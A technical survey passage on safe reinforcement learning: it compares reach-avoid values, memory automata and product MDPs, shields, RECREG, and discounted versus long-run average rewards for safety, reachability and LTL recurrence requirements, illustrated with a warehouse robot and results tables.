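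Without discounting, the value of a policy is the probability that it arrives before it fails. With a discount factor β, it is the average of β^τ over the runs that arrive safely, where τ is the step of arrival, and runs that fail or never arrive count as 0. The best value satisfies

V(s) = 1 in the base set, 0 in a failure state, and β · max over a of V(s′) elsewhere.

This is again a contraction. If nothing is random, a policy that arrives safely after N steps has the value βᴺ, and one that never arrives safely has the value 0. So even with discounting, V is positive exactly when safe arrival is possible. Yun and colleagues prove this for every β between 0 and 1, not just in the limit, so the slope that caused errors in the margin equation cannot cause them here. Discounting also favours the quickest safe route, which is useful when the system has limited time to recover.

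They prove this equivalence only for deterministic systems. In a stochastic system, a positive value means only that safe arrival has a nonzero probability, and discounting can rank a riskier policy above a safer one. At β = 0.99, a policy that arrives in 10 steps with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails has a value of 0.72, while one that always arrives but takes 50 steps has a value of 0.61. The riskier policy has the higher value because the discounted value is the probability of arriving before an imaginary interruption, which occurs with probability 1 − β after each step.

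Yun and colleagues prefer this yes-or-no formulation to margins for training such a recovery policy. They argue that margins make training delicate because the learned value also depends on the scale and shape chosen for the margin function.

PS2-RL first trains a recovery policy, then uses it as a backup while training another policy for the task. A state counts as recoverable if the backup, simulated from that state with a known model of the system, stays safe and reaches the base set within a fixed time. A final layer replaces each action the task policy proposes with the closest action that keeps the system recoverable. The safety guarantee holds even if the backup is poorly trained. A poor backup makes fewer states recoverable, which restricts the task policy and lowers its reward.

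The PS2-RL experiments used a vehicle that had to stay in its lane and a quadrotor that flew a loop under a ceiling. In both tasks, the target path was designed to leave the safe region, so a safe policy could not follow it perfectly. Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes after each. The errors in the table are typical distances from the path.

| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
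|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| SAC with a heavy fixed penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

The learned backup helped most near the ceiling, where it could recover from 69 per cent of the tested states, compared with 36 per cent for the hand-designed one. The heavy penalty did surprisingly well on safety but made the agent follow the path less closely. PS2-RL also had the advantage of an exact model of how the vehicle and the quadrotor move, which SAC-Lagrangian and CPO lacked.

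When Yun and colleagues removed the final layer from the trained quadrotor policy, none of its episodes were safe. The task policy had learned to rely on the layer to keep it below the ceiling. The system's safety depends on the layer and on the model that the layer uses to simulate the backup, so the proof does not cover a gust of wind that the model leaves out.

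## Rules about order and response

The warehouse robot's third requirement is to stay still after an alarm until somebody presses the reset button. Whether a movement breaks this rule depends on what happened earlier, while a cost c(s, a) depends only on the current state and action.

### Two histories, one state

Suppose the alarm is a short beep at step 0, and the robot then waits. On half of the runs somebody presses the reset button at step 5, and on the other half nobody does. Either way, at step 10 the robot is on the same square with the same battery charge. It is allowed to roll north only on the runs with a reset, but the state and action are the same on all runs, so the cost c(s, north) is also the same.

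Changing the cost function elsewhere does not help. Two policies might both wait until step 10, the last step of the run. The first then rolls north only if there was a reset. The second tosses a coin and rolls north on heads. At every step, each combination of state and action is equally likely under both policies, so their expected costs are equal for every cost function and discount factor. But the first policy never breaks the rule, and the second breaks it on a quarter of runs.

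Sauté RL's remaining budget is a form of memory, but it reflects only the total cost so far, not the order of events. Without discounting, it has the same value whether the reset came before or after the alarm.

### Adding a memory bit

One extra bit, b, is enough to repair this. The robot updates it at every step, before acting:

- If somebody presses the reset button, b becomes 0.
- Otherwise, if the alarm sounds, b becomes 1.
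- Otherwise, b keeps its value.

The state is now the pair (s, b). When the robot takes action a, the next state s′ has probability P(s′ | s, a), as before, and b and s′ determine the next bit. The pairs therefore form an ordinary MDP, called the product MDP, with 2,000 states if the original had 1,000. The cost is 1 whenever the robot moves while b = 1, and 0 otherwise. At γ_c = 0.99, the expected cost is now 0.25 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.23 for the coin-tossing policy and 0 for the obedient policy.

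The robot's policy, like the cost, must depend on the bit. A stationary policy on the original states must treat both histories the same way, but a stationary policy on the state-bit pairs can wait in (s, 1) and roll in (s, 0).

The designer can build the product without knowing the transition probabilities. *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (2021) notes that the product's probabilities are then unknown too. To simulate one step of the product, a program takes one step in the original environment and updates the memory. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) uses this construction as its basic example of changing an MDP that a learner can only sample.

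### Deadlines and the size of the memory

A heavy robot cannot stop immediately, so a more realistic rule allows it three steps to come to rest after an alarm and then requires it to stay at rest until the reset. A single bit cannot track the deadline, so the memory needs a counter.

| Memory state | Next memory state, if there is no reset |
|---|---|
| Clear | If the alarm sounds: "hold" if the robot is at rest, otherwise "3 left" |
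| 3 left | "Hold" if at rest, otherwise "2 left" |
| 2 left | "Hold" if at rest, otherwise "1 left" |
| 1 left | "Hold" if at rest, otherwise "violated" |
| Hold | "Hold" if at rest, otherwise "violated" |
| Violated | "Violated" |

A reset returns the memory to "clear" from every state except "violated". A second alarm during the countdown changes nothing, because the first deadline is stricter.

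This table describes a finite automaton. A safety property is called regular if a finite automaton can recognise all its bad prefixes. Every safety property that LTL can express is regular, but there are also regular properties that LTL cannot express, such as "stand still on every even-numbered step". "Never make more deliveries than there have been orders" is a safety property but not a regular one, because the number of open orders can grow without limit.

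A deadline of k steps adds k memory states, but an exact delay needs far more. If the robot must be at rest exactly n steps after every alarm, it has to remember whether the alarm sounded at each of the last n steps, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. For n = 30, that is more than a billion. Requiring the robot to be at rest at some point within 30 steps of every alarm needs only about 30 states, because one stop satisfies the rule for every alarm so far. In the worst case, the automaton for an LTL safety formula grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length. The state counts of separate rules also multiply, so ten rules with one bit each can need 1,024 memory states.

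### The pit again

The memory never leaves "violated", so a run breaks the rule exactly when it enters that state. The probability of breaking the rule in the original MDP therefore equals the probability of reaching "violated" in the product. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) proves this for every regular safety property. The alarm rule is now "never enter a violating state", so a discounted cost with a positive budget fails here just as it does for the pit.

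Several methods that add memory also change the discounting. Goodall and Belardinelli train a backup policy with a discount factor of 1 until the first violation and γ < 1 afterwards. If each step in the "violated" state has a cost of 1, every run that breaks the rule has a total cost of 1/(1 − γ), whenever the violation occurs, and every other run has a total cost of 0. Minimising the expected cost therefore minimises the probability of a violation.

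Li and Fu (2018), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Probabilistic Temporal Logic Constraints*, set the discount factor to 1 for the same purpose. For a rule such as "do not enter the loading bay until the gate is open", they hold the state fixed once the robot enters the bay or the gate opens, and count 1 only if the gate opened first. The expected total is the probability that the gate opens first. The rule needs no extra memory because the outcome is settled at that moment. The alarm rule starts afresh with every alarm, so this method would not work for it.

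In 2021, Krishna Kalagarla, Rahul Jain and Pierluigi Nuzzo combined discounted rewards with general LTL constraints, which have no discount factor, in MDPs with known probabilities. They used one occupancy measure for the discounted reward and another for the formula, and tied both to a single policy with a mixed-integer linear program. Such programs can take exponential time to solve, unlike the linear program for an ordinary constrained MDP.

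*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) applies the requirement to a whole finite episode. The cost counts violations without discounting, and the count must be zero with probability at least p, with a stated confidence based on test episodes. Starting from a uniform prior, it takes 298 episodes without a violation to be 95 per cent confident that a policy keeps its rule in at least 99 per cent of episodes. Belzner and Wirsing look for policies without memory, so a designer would have to add the alarm bit to the state first.

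### Shields

A shield blocks dangerous actions while the robot is running, instead of using costs to discourage them. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced this approach to reinforcement learning in 2018. Their shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions at each step or replaces an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it.

The shield's construction combines the automaton with a simplified model of the environment and treats everything the robot does not control as an opponent. An action is safe if, whatever the opponent does, the robot can still avoid the automaton's "violated" state forever. The model must specify which next states are possible but does not need their probabilities.

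Such a shield can restrict the robot long before any alarm. Suppose the robot can lose one unit of speed per step and must stop within three steps of an alarm. It can do so only if its speed is at most 3 when the alarm sounds. Since the alarm may sound at any step, the shield must block every acceleration from 3 to 4, even while the memory is "clear". With a cost on late stopping instead of a shield, the robot would learn this limit only after missing some deadlines.

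Goodall and Belardinelli object that designers usually build these models from a pessimistic view of the environment, which limits classical shields to known environments or simple rules. Some rules, such as "never turn left twice in a row", need no model because the robot's own choice determines the next memory state. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (2022) uses automata that read sequences of actions, and disables any controllable action that would lead to a forbidden memory state. The original alarm rule is similarly easy to enforce if the robot can always stay put, because the shield can then block every move while b = 1.

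Later shields allow a small risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced ProbShield, which divides the permitted probability of failure among the possible next states and requires the exact transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires only a set that contains the true probabilities. It bounds the risk of violation for each pair of abstract state and memory state, and the bound must hold for every member of the set. Other recent papers also reduce the knowledge needed. *ProSh* (2025) shields a model-free learner, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the model, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses recorded data.

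### RECREG and its guarantee

RECREG trains a task policy for reward and a backup policy for safety, both on the product MDP. Before each action, RECREG estimates the probability that the robot will ever break the rule if it takes the task policy's action and then follows the backup policy. The robot takes the task policy's action if this probability is below a threshold ε_t, and otherwise takes the backup policy's action.

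If the backup's own risk from the start is below ε and the thresholds sum to at most ε, the total probability of a violation is at most the sum of the two, and so at most 2ε. Goodall and Belardinelli claim a bound of ε, which is not quite right because the backup may take risks before the task policy acts. Let ε = 0.1, with a threshold of 0.001 at each of 100 steps. The run starts on a plank where every action has a 9 per cent risk, so the backup has to cross. Each of the other 99 steps then offers a shortcut with a risk of 0.0009, and the shield allows them all, which brings the total risk to about 17 per cent. For use in practice, Goodall and Belardinelli describe a running balance that subtracts the immediate risk at each step, and this should avoid the problem.

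The method has three versions, which use known transition probabilities, learned ones, or no model. The theorem for learned probabilities requires on the order of (H/ε′)²·S visits to each state-action pair, where H is the number of steps to look ahead, ε′ is the allowed error, and S is the number of states of the world. S doesn't count the robot's memory states because the rules for updating its memory are already known.

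RECREG was tested on a 15 × 15 grid where a random action replaces the robot's chosen one 10 per cent of the time. Coloured cells give reward. If the robot steps on a bomb, it must reach a cell marked M and stay there for two steps, all within ten steps. The automaton that tracks this rule has 22 memory states, so the product of grid and automaton has 225 × 22 = 4,950 states. Each method was trained ten times, and the table shows averages over the last 100 episodes, each 250 steps long.

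| Method | Reward | Episodes that kept the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without a constraint | 32.7 | 0% |
| Q-learning with a fixed penalty | 22.4 | 94.7% |
| CPO | 11.3 | 97.4% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 19.1 | 96.8% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 21.3 | 97.9% |
| RECREG, no model | 26.5 | 97.9% |
| RECREG, learned model | 23.2 | 99.6% |
| ProbShield, known model | 19.0 | 98.5% |
| RECREG, known model | 26.3 | 99.7% |

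Which methods passed depends on the threshold. The results are graded against 99 per cent, but the appendix sets 97.5 per cent for this grid and gives CPO and the Lagrangian methods a matching budget of 0.025. TRPO-Lagrangian and every version of RECREG pass at 97.5 per cent, and CPO narrowly misses. Only the two versions of RECREG with a model pass at 99 per cent. RECREG without a model was as safe as TRPO-Lagrangian and earned about a quarter more reward.

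The theorem for learned probabilities does not explain the good results. With the settings used here (H = 12, ε′ = 0.0005 and 225 states), it would require about 130 billion visits to each state and action, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Memory need not slow learning much. When the robot moves from s to s′, the learner can work out how each of the 22 memory states would have changed, so one step gives 22 training examples. Without this reuse, the model-free version learned slowly and ended with a low probability of keeping the rule. The size of the world was a bigger problem. In a small Pacman game with 8,124 states and a simple rule against touching the ghost, the model-free version kept the rule in only 89 per cent of episodes, against a target of 99 per cent. The version with a learned model reached 98 per cent but collected almost no reward.

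Goodall and Belardinelli also built a neural-network version and tested it on the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The agent broke the rule about 2.5 times per 10,000 steps, compared with 18 for the same kind of agent without a constraint, and earned slightly more reward. The threshold was 0.01 at every step, which adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps. The resulting bound on the total probability is uninformative because it is greater than 1.

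### What rewards without memory cannot express

The alarm rule is one case of a general limit. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel and colleagues, defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of runs of a fixed length. It shows that each kind includes tasks that no reward based only on the present state and action can express.

One of their counterexamples, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) restates, has two states, and a policy is acceptable if it chooses different actions in them. In the warehouse, the robot might shuttle between halls A and B and have to return by a different lane from the one it came by. It can use the north lane (N) or the south lane (S) in each direction. The total cost of a policy is a part for trips from A plus a part for trips from B, so

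cost(N, S) + cost(S, N) = cost(N, N) + cost(S, S).

If both acceptable policies on the left are within a budget d, the left side is at most 2d, and so is the right side. At least one of the forbidden policies is therefore also within the budget, whatever the discount factor. The problem goes away if the robot remembers its last lane, because the cost can then be 1 whenever it uses the same lane again.

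*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several memoryless rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In the example, one budget could limit the north lane to half of the trips and another could do the same for the south lane, after a correction for discounting. But a robot that tosses a coin before every trip also stays within both budgets, even though it repeats its last lane half the time. The result is therefore little help for most constrained learning algorithms, because they train randomised policies.

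Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found in 2023 that a single memoryless reward also cannot express most tasks with several objectives, most attitudes to risk, or most of what they call modal tasks. A modal task concerns what could happen, as in "always be able to get back to the start". A record of the past is not enough to express such a task, because two robots may have the same history even though a door has locked behind only one of them, if neither tries the door. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can mark the states from which return is possible and penalise the others, but no cost function chosen in advance will be right for every environment.

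Adding memory to the reward does not overcome the limits of discounting either. A reward machine is a reward function with a finite internal memory, like the automaton above. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an ordering of policies that reward machines can express but memoryless rewards cannot. However, Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward, even one that depends on the entire history, can replace a safety requirement for all transition probabilities. For some probabilities, the policy with the most reward is not the one most likely to stay safe.

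Memory is enough for this purpose if the long-run average replaces the discounted sum. The machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until the first violation and 0 afterwards. A run that keeps the rule averages 1 and any other run averages 0, so the expected average equals the probability of keeping the rule.

### Wrong labels and wrong formulas

These guarantees all assume that the automaton receives correct labels. Suppose the robot's microphone misses one alarm in 100, and ten alarms sound a day. About once every ten days, the bit then stays at 0 when it should be 1. If the robot moves after a missed alarm, it incurs no cost, the shield does not intervene, and the log shows no violation.

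Memory also makes sensor errors last longer. The next reading can correct a misjudged distance from the pit, but if the robot misses a beep, the bit stays wrong until the next alarm. A missed reset is safer, but it leaves the robot standing still indefinitely, even though it is obeying the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) criticises shields that treat each action as simply safe or unsafe. Its shields treat noisy sensor readings as probabilities and adjust the policy accordingly. This accounts for uncertain readings, but not for wrong readings that the sensor reports with high confidence.

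The formula can be wrong too. One rule in the RECREG experiments requires a robot that reaches a bomb to stay there for one more step. Its printed formula is (¬B ∧ X B) → X B, where B means "on a bomb". This is true of every run, because X B appears on both sides of the arrow. A formula that matches the description is G((¬B ∧ X B) → X X B). The rule about cell M has a similar flaw. Its formula requires that "if the robot is on M, it is on M at the next step" hold at some point within ten steps, which is true immediately whenever the robot is not on M. The experiments must have used different automata, since agents broke both rules. But a designer who compiled the printed formulas would get a shield that never blocks an action and a cost that is always zero.

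## Goals to be reached eventually or again and again

The warehouse robot's last two requirements are to deliver a parcel eventually and to visit the charger again and again. Unlike the alarm rule, these have no definite step at which the robot breaks them. Discounting suits such requirements badly, because a high-cost action counts for less the longer the robot puts it off.

### Putting off the delivery

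Suppose the robot is in a hall with a parcel. Waiting costs nothing. To deliver the parcel, it has to drive through a dusty doorway, which costs 1, with no costs afterwards. The robot must deliver almost surely, at the lowest expected discounted cost. Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021) use an example of this form to show that such a problem may have no best policy, in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*.

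If the robot drives through the doorway with probability q at each step, its expected cost J satisfies J = q + γ_c(1 − q)J, so

J = q / (1 − γ_c(1 − q)).

The table gives the cost for γ_c = 0.9.

| q | Average step of delivery | Expected discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10th | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 100th | 0.092 |
| 0.001 | 1,000th | 0.0099 |

The robot delivers with probability one as long as q is positive. Lowering q always lowers the cost, which can be made arbitrarily close to zero. But only a robot that never delivers has a cost of exactly zero, so for every policy that meets the requirement, there is another that meets it at a lower cost.

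Adding a cost for waiting helps only if that cost is high enough. With a cost of w per step, waiting forever has a total discounted cost of w/(1 − γ_c), and delaying delivery lowers the total cost whenever this is below 1. Savas and colleagues mention w = 0.1 with discount factors below 0.1, but by this formula any factor below 0.9 has the same effect. At γ_c = 0.99, the designer has to set w above 0.01 to make immediate delivery the best choice.

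As with the pit, the robot can meet a budget on discounted cost by waiting. With γ_c = 0.99 and a budget of 0.1, it can enter the doorway after 230 steps without exceeding the budget.

Without discounting, the delivery costs 1 whenever it happens, so the robot neither gains nor loses by waiting. Savas and colleagues object that undiscounted formulations give the designer no way to weigh the short term against the long term.

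### Testing whether a best policy exists

Savas and colleagues give a test that takes three steps, each of them fast:

1. For every state, compute the highest probability of ever reaching the target, and delete the actions that lower it.
2. With the remaining actions, compute the lowest discounted cost, ignoring the target.
3. Keep only the actions that achieve this cost, and compute the highest probability of reaching the target with them.

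A best policy exists exactly when the probability in step 3 is as high as the original one. In the hall, step 1 deletes nothing, because a robot that waits can still deliver later. The cost found in step 2 is zero. After step 3 the robot can only wait, so the probability of delivery drops from 1 to 0 and there is no best policy.

When the test fails, Savas and colleagues take the minimum-cost policy from step 2 and give every other remaining action a small probability, so that the robot cannot linger forever. They prove that a small enough probability brings the cost within any chosen margin of the minimum, while the robot still reaches the target with the highest possible probability.

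A designer wouldn't want this near-optimal policy in the hall. To come within 0.01 of the minimum at γ_c = 0.9, the robot has to wait about 1,000 steps on average, and with a more accurate solution it waits even longer.

If the search is restricted to deterministic stationary policies, a best one always exists, because there are only finitely many. In the hall example, the best one delivers at once. But deciding whether any such policy reaches the target with the highest probability and stays within a cost limit is NP-complete. The proof relies on discounting, which makes later costs smaller. It puts a cost only on the last move into the target and sets the limit so low that the robot must first pass through every other place. Finding such a route is the Hamiltonian path problem.

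For larger problems, Savas and colleagues propose an approximation that discounts each cost by the earliest step at which the robot could have reached the state where it incurs the cost, instead of the step at which it acts there. They introduce this to make the computation tractable, but it also removes the incentive to wait, because the earliest possible arrival at the doorway stays the same however long the robot waits.

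### Why no budget expresses "again and again"

The charger rule, G F charger, depends entirely on the infinite future, while a discounted sum depends almost entirely on the early steps. Suppose the robot receives 1 for every step at the charger, with γ = 0.99. A robot that sits there for the first 100 steps and never returns collects about 63, while one that comes back every tenth step forever collects about 10.

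A better choice of costs does not solve the problem. Suppose a robot in a parking bay sets off for the charger with probability q at each step, and shuttles between the charger and the hall once it has left. It almost surely visits the charger again and again if q is positive, but never visits it if q = 0. With bounded costs and a discount factor below 1, the expected discounted cost changes continuously with q, so if all the policies with positive q are within the budget, the policy with q = 0 is too.

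This holds for every budget and cost function, even if the costs depend on the whole history and the designer knows all the transition probabilities. It also holds for "eventually deliver", with the doorway in place of the charger. A budget of zero can express the pit rule, "never, almost surely", but it does not permit exactly the right policies for delivery or recurrence.

A stricter requirement can still guarantee eventual delivery. If T is the step of delivery, then γᵀ is at most 1, and it is 0 if the robot never delivers, so a policy with E[γᵀ] ≥ 0.9 delivers with probability at least 0.9. But at γ = 0.99 this requirement rules out a robot that always delivers after 11 steps. A minimum on discounted visits to the charger doesn't guarantee that the robot keeps returning if the robot can exceed that minimum, because it can then make enough visits early and stop.

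### What rewards cannot replace

Most research in this area is about a slightly different problem, which is whether a designer can choose rewards so that the policy with the most reward is also the one most likely to satisfy a formula. The designer knows the states, actions and labels but not the transition probabilities, so an optimality-preserving translation from formulas to rewards would have to work for all possible transition probabilities.

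Alur and colleagues prove that no such translation into discounted rewards exists for reachability, as none exists for safety. Their argument applies to a robot that can give its parcel to a courier or drop it into a chute. The courier delivers the parcel at once with probability p and otherwise loses it. A parcel in the chute comes out with probability u at each step.

If p = 1 and u = 0, the courier always delivers and the chute never does, so the rewards must favour the courier by some margin. If p is slightly below 1 and u slightly above 0, the chute is the better choice, because it eventually delivers with probability 1. But if u is small enough, the parcel will probably stay stuck for so long that discounting makes any later reward negligible, and the courier still has the higher expected discounted reward. With a reward of 1 on delivery, γ = 0.99, p = 0.99 and u = 0.001, that expected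 reward is 0.99 for the courier and about 0.09 for the chute.

A designer who knew u could raise the reward for using the chute, but the translation has to set the rewards without using u. Memory does not help either, because the argument depends only on late rewards being small. Reachability is part of LTL, so no translation into discounted reward machines can cover all of LTL.

One could also try changing the MDP as well as the reward. Alur and colleagues define a class of such changes, called step-wise sampling-based reductions. The new MDP may have extra memory or end a run at random, as long as a program can simulate each of its steps by taking at most one step in the original. The product MDP is an example. They call a reduction robust if every policy close enough to optimal in the new problem is also close to optimal in the original. Learners need this property because they usually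 find only approximately optimal policies.

No robust reduction turns safety or reachability into discounted rewards. The proof for safety uses two nearly identical worlds in which a robot on a ledge can stand still or jump. In the first, standing is always safe and jumping is always fatal, so the robot should stand. In the second, the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping at each step it stands still, and a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a jump. A robot that stands forever is then certain to fall eventually, so jumping maximises the probability of staying safe forever, even though it is certain to fail in the first world.

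Discounted problems do not have such jumps, because a tiny change in the probabilities changes every policy's discounted value only slightly. The best policy for one world is therefore nearly the best for the other. A reduction cannot use the probabilities, so it turns the two worlds into new MDPs that are also nearly identical. If the reduction were robust, some policy would have to be nearly optimal in both original worlds, but no such policy exists.

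The example also gives a reason to doubt the safety objective itself. At ten steps a second, a robot that stands on the second ledge survives an hour with probability 0.96, and few designers would want it to jump. The theorem shows that discounted rewards cannot reproduce every preference of an infinite-horizon objective, but designers can do without some of those preferences. In the courier example, by contrast, the chute is clearly better if it is acceptable for a parcel to take a few minutes.

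Both theorems concern rewards to maximise, which only have to make the right policy optimal. They do not directly rule out a cost budget, which has to permit the right set of policies. The parking-bay argument does cover budgets, and it holds even when the probabilities are known.

### Discounting visits instead of steps

Most methods for full LTL begin with a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if the run visits its accepting memory states infinitely often. In the product MDP, every LTL formula then becomes a recurrence requirement like the charger rule.

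The usual variant for reinforcement learning, the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, sometimes requires a guess. For "eventually stay in hall A forever, or in hall B forever", the guess is when the robot has settled and in which hall. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats the guess as an extra action that changes the memory but not the robot's position. The robot cannot take back a wrong guess during a run, but it can guess differently in the next training episode.

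The simplest reward is a fixed amount for each visit to an accepting state. Alur and colleagues report that a policy that is optimal for this reward is not always optimal for the rule. Suppose one route leads with probability 0.9 to a hall where the robot passes the charger every second step, and otherwise to a dead end. Another route leads with certainty to a hall where it passes the charger every tenth step. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per visit makes the first route worth about 45 and the second about 10. The reward favors the first route because visits there are more frequent, but the rule requires only that the visits never stop, which the second route guarantees. Raising γ does not help, because the ratio stays near 4.5.

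Ernst Moritz Hahn and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019. Each visit to an accepting state ends the run with probability 1 − λ, and the robot receives a reward if the run ends this way. A robot that keeps visiting accepting states almost surely receives the reward, whether it visits every second step or every tenth. The two routes then have their correct values, 0.9 and 1.

λ is hard to choose. Suppose that on a third route the charger's door jams permanently with probability 0.001 after each visit, so the robot is certain to lose access eventually. With λ = 0.99, the robot still wins the prize before the door jams with probability 0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.91, which is more than the 0.9 for the first route. Setting λ = 0.999 lowers this to 0.50, so the first route correctly ranks higher. But if the door jams with probability 0.0001, the third route ranks higher even with λ = 0.999.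 In this example, 1 − λ must be small compared with the probability of a jam, which the learner does not know.

Bozkurt and colleagues point out another problem. Without discounting, Q-learning, a standard method that repeatedly updates a table of estimated values, can get stuck on wrong values, as in the example of the parked robot. They therefore use two discount factors:

- In an accepting state, the reward is 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B.
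- In every other state, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ, which is much closer to 1.

If a robot returns to an accepting state after every n steps, its value at each visit is

V = (1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γⁿ⁻¹).

If γ were exactly 1, this would be 1 for every n. With γ slightly below 1, long gaps between visits reduce the value slightly, but the equation for V has a unique solution, so Q-learning converges.

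Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of every memoryless policy in the product MDP approaches its probability of satisfying the formula as both discount factors approach 1, provided that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0. The next table gives the values of four behaviours, calculated with the factors from their experiments, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. The first behaviour's value is 0.9 times the value in the hall with frequent visits.

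| Behaviour | True probability of endless visits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Every second step, if the robot avoids the dead end | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Every tenth step, with certainty | 1 | 0.99 |
| Every 1,000th step, with certainty | 1 | 0.50 |
| Every second step, until the door jams (probability 0.001 per visit) | 0 | 0.91 |

The method ranks the first two behaviours correctly but scores the other two wrongly. Raising γ_B would lower the value of the jamming door, but γ would then have to move even closer to 1, or the robot with long gaps between visits would score even worse.

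Since a finite product MDP has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, there is a threshold for the discount factor above which the best policy for the reward is also the best for the formula. The proof sets this threshold using the smallest difference between the satisfaction probabilities of any two policies, so a learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities cannot compute it. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) likewise guarantees an optimal policy only for a discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Its automaton has several sets of accepting transitions and records which ones have been visited, so the agent earns a reward for taking a transition from a set it has neglected.

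The two-factor method is closer to the prize scheme than it looks. Alur and colleagues show that any set of state-dependent discount factors is equivalent to a single factor plus a chance of ending the run. For the factors used in the experiments, the equivalent is a discount factor of 0.99999 everywhere and about a 1 per cent chance that the run ends after each visit.

In one experiment by Bozkurt and colleagues, a simulated robot had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, avoid a danger zone, and notify an adult if the baby woke. The automaton had 47 memory states and the product MDP had 940 states. After 100,000 training episodes, the robot had learned to travel between the baby and the charger, and to take the shortest path to the adult when the baby was awake. In a second task, the robot had to reach a safe room without entering an unsafe one. The shortest route carried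 a 20 per cent risk, and the robot learned a detour that avoided this risk almost surely. These results show that the default factors can work on small grids, where gaps between visits are short.

### Replacing the discounted sum with an average

Alur and colleagues show that a long-run average can express reachability as well as safety. Recurrence is still difficult to express, because a robot that visits the charger once every million steps earns almost the same average reward for its visits as one that never goes. A route with a 90 per cent chance of frequent visits can therefore earn more than one on which the robot is certain to keep visiting, but only rarely.

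Alur and colleagues proved that no finite reward machine that reads only labels, such as "at the charger", avoids this problem in every MDP. They left open whether a machine built for a particular set of states and actions could avoid it. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that it can. Their result covers all ω-regular properties, which are the properties of endless runs that a finite automaton can recognise. These include every property expressible in LTL.

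In the first case, the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The construction uses end components, which are sets of states and actions within which the robot can stay forever and get from any state to any other. Almost every run eventually settles in one. If that component contains the charger, the robot can satisfy the rule there.

A robot rewarded for every step in such a component might wait in a corner of it forever, so Le and colleagues choose a smaller component, here called a patrol, with exactly one prescribed action in each state. A robot that follows the patrol visits all its states again and again, including the charger. The machine gives a reward of 1 for every step on the patrol, but if the robot deviates from a prescribed action, the reward is 0 from then on.

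A long patrol now earns the same average as a short one, so rare visits are no longer a disadvantage. Le and colleagues prove two facts:

- No policy's expected average reward exceeds its probability of satisfying the formula.
- For every policy, some policy has an average reward at least as high as the first policy's probability of satisfying the formula.

The highest average reward therefore equals the highest probability, and any policy that reaches the first also reaches the second.

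If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine records each transition that occurs and computes the patrols from this record. A robot that deviates from a patrol earns nothing until it discovers a new transition. The construction remains correct, but the machine can become enormous. With five positions, two memory states and two actions, there are 100 possible transitions and up to 2¹⁰⁰ possible records, or about 10³⁰. When the possible transitions are known, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

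The reduction is also robust, in that a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best satisfies the formula with a probability within ε of the best. This does not contradict Alur and colleagues' theorem, which concerns target problems that tolerate small changes in the transition probabilities. Average reward is not such a target, because a small change can alter it greatly. In the ledge example, a one-in-a-million risk of slipping lowers the long-run average from 1 to 0.

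The memory of past events is essential. Le and colleagues consider a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. After the visit, it drives around forever just like a car that has never been there. If the reward depends only on the current transition, the two cars have the same long-run average reward, even though only one has met the requirement.

Le and colleagues learn a policy by solving a series of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the allowed error is 1/k and the allowed probability of failure is 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so almost surely only finitely many rounds fail. From some round on, every policy the algorithm produces is optimal for the average reward, though nobody can tell which round that is. This settled another question Alur and colleagues had left open, whether any algorithm can learn optimal policies for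 LTL in the limit. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) continues the work on average rewards.

The translation can also serve as a constraint. The average reward never exceeds the probability of satisfying the formula, so requiring an average of at least 0.95 guarantees a probability of at least 0.95. But this constraint can be much stricter than the original rule. If the prescribed patrol runs between the charger and an empty hall, the machine stops giving reward as soon as the robot leaves the patrol to deliver a parcel, even though a robot that delivers parcels and keeps returning to the charger obeys the rule.

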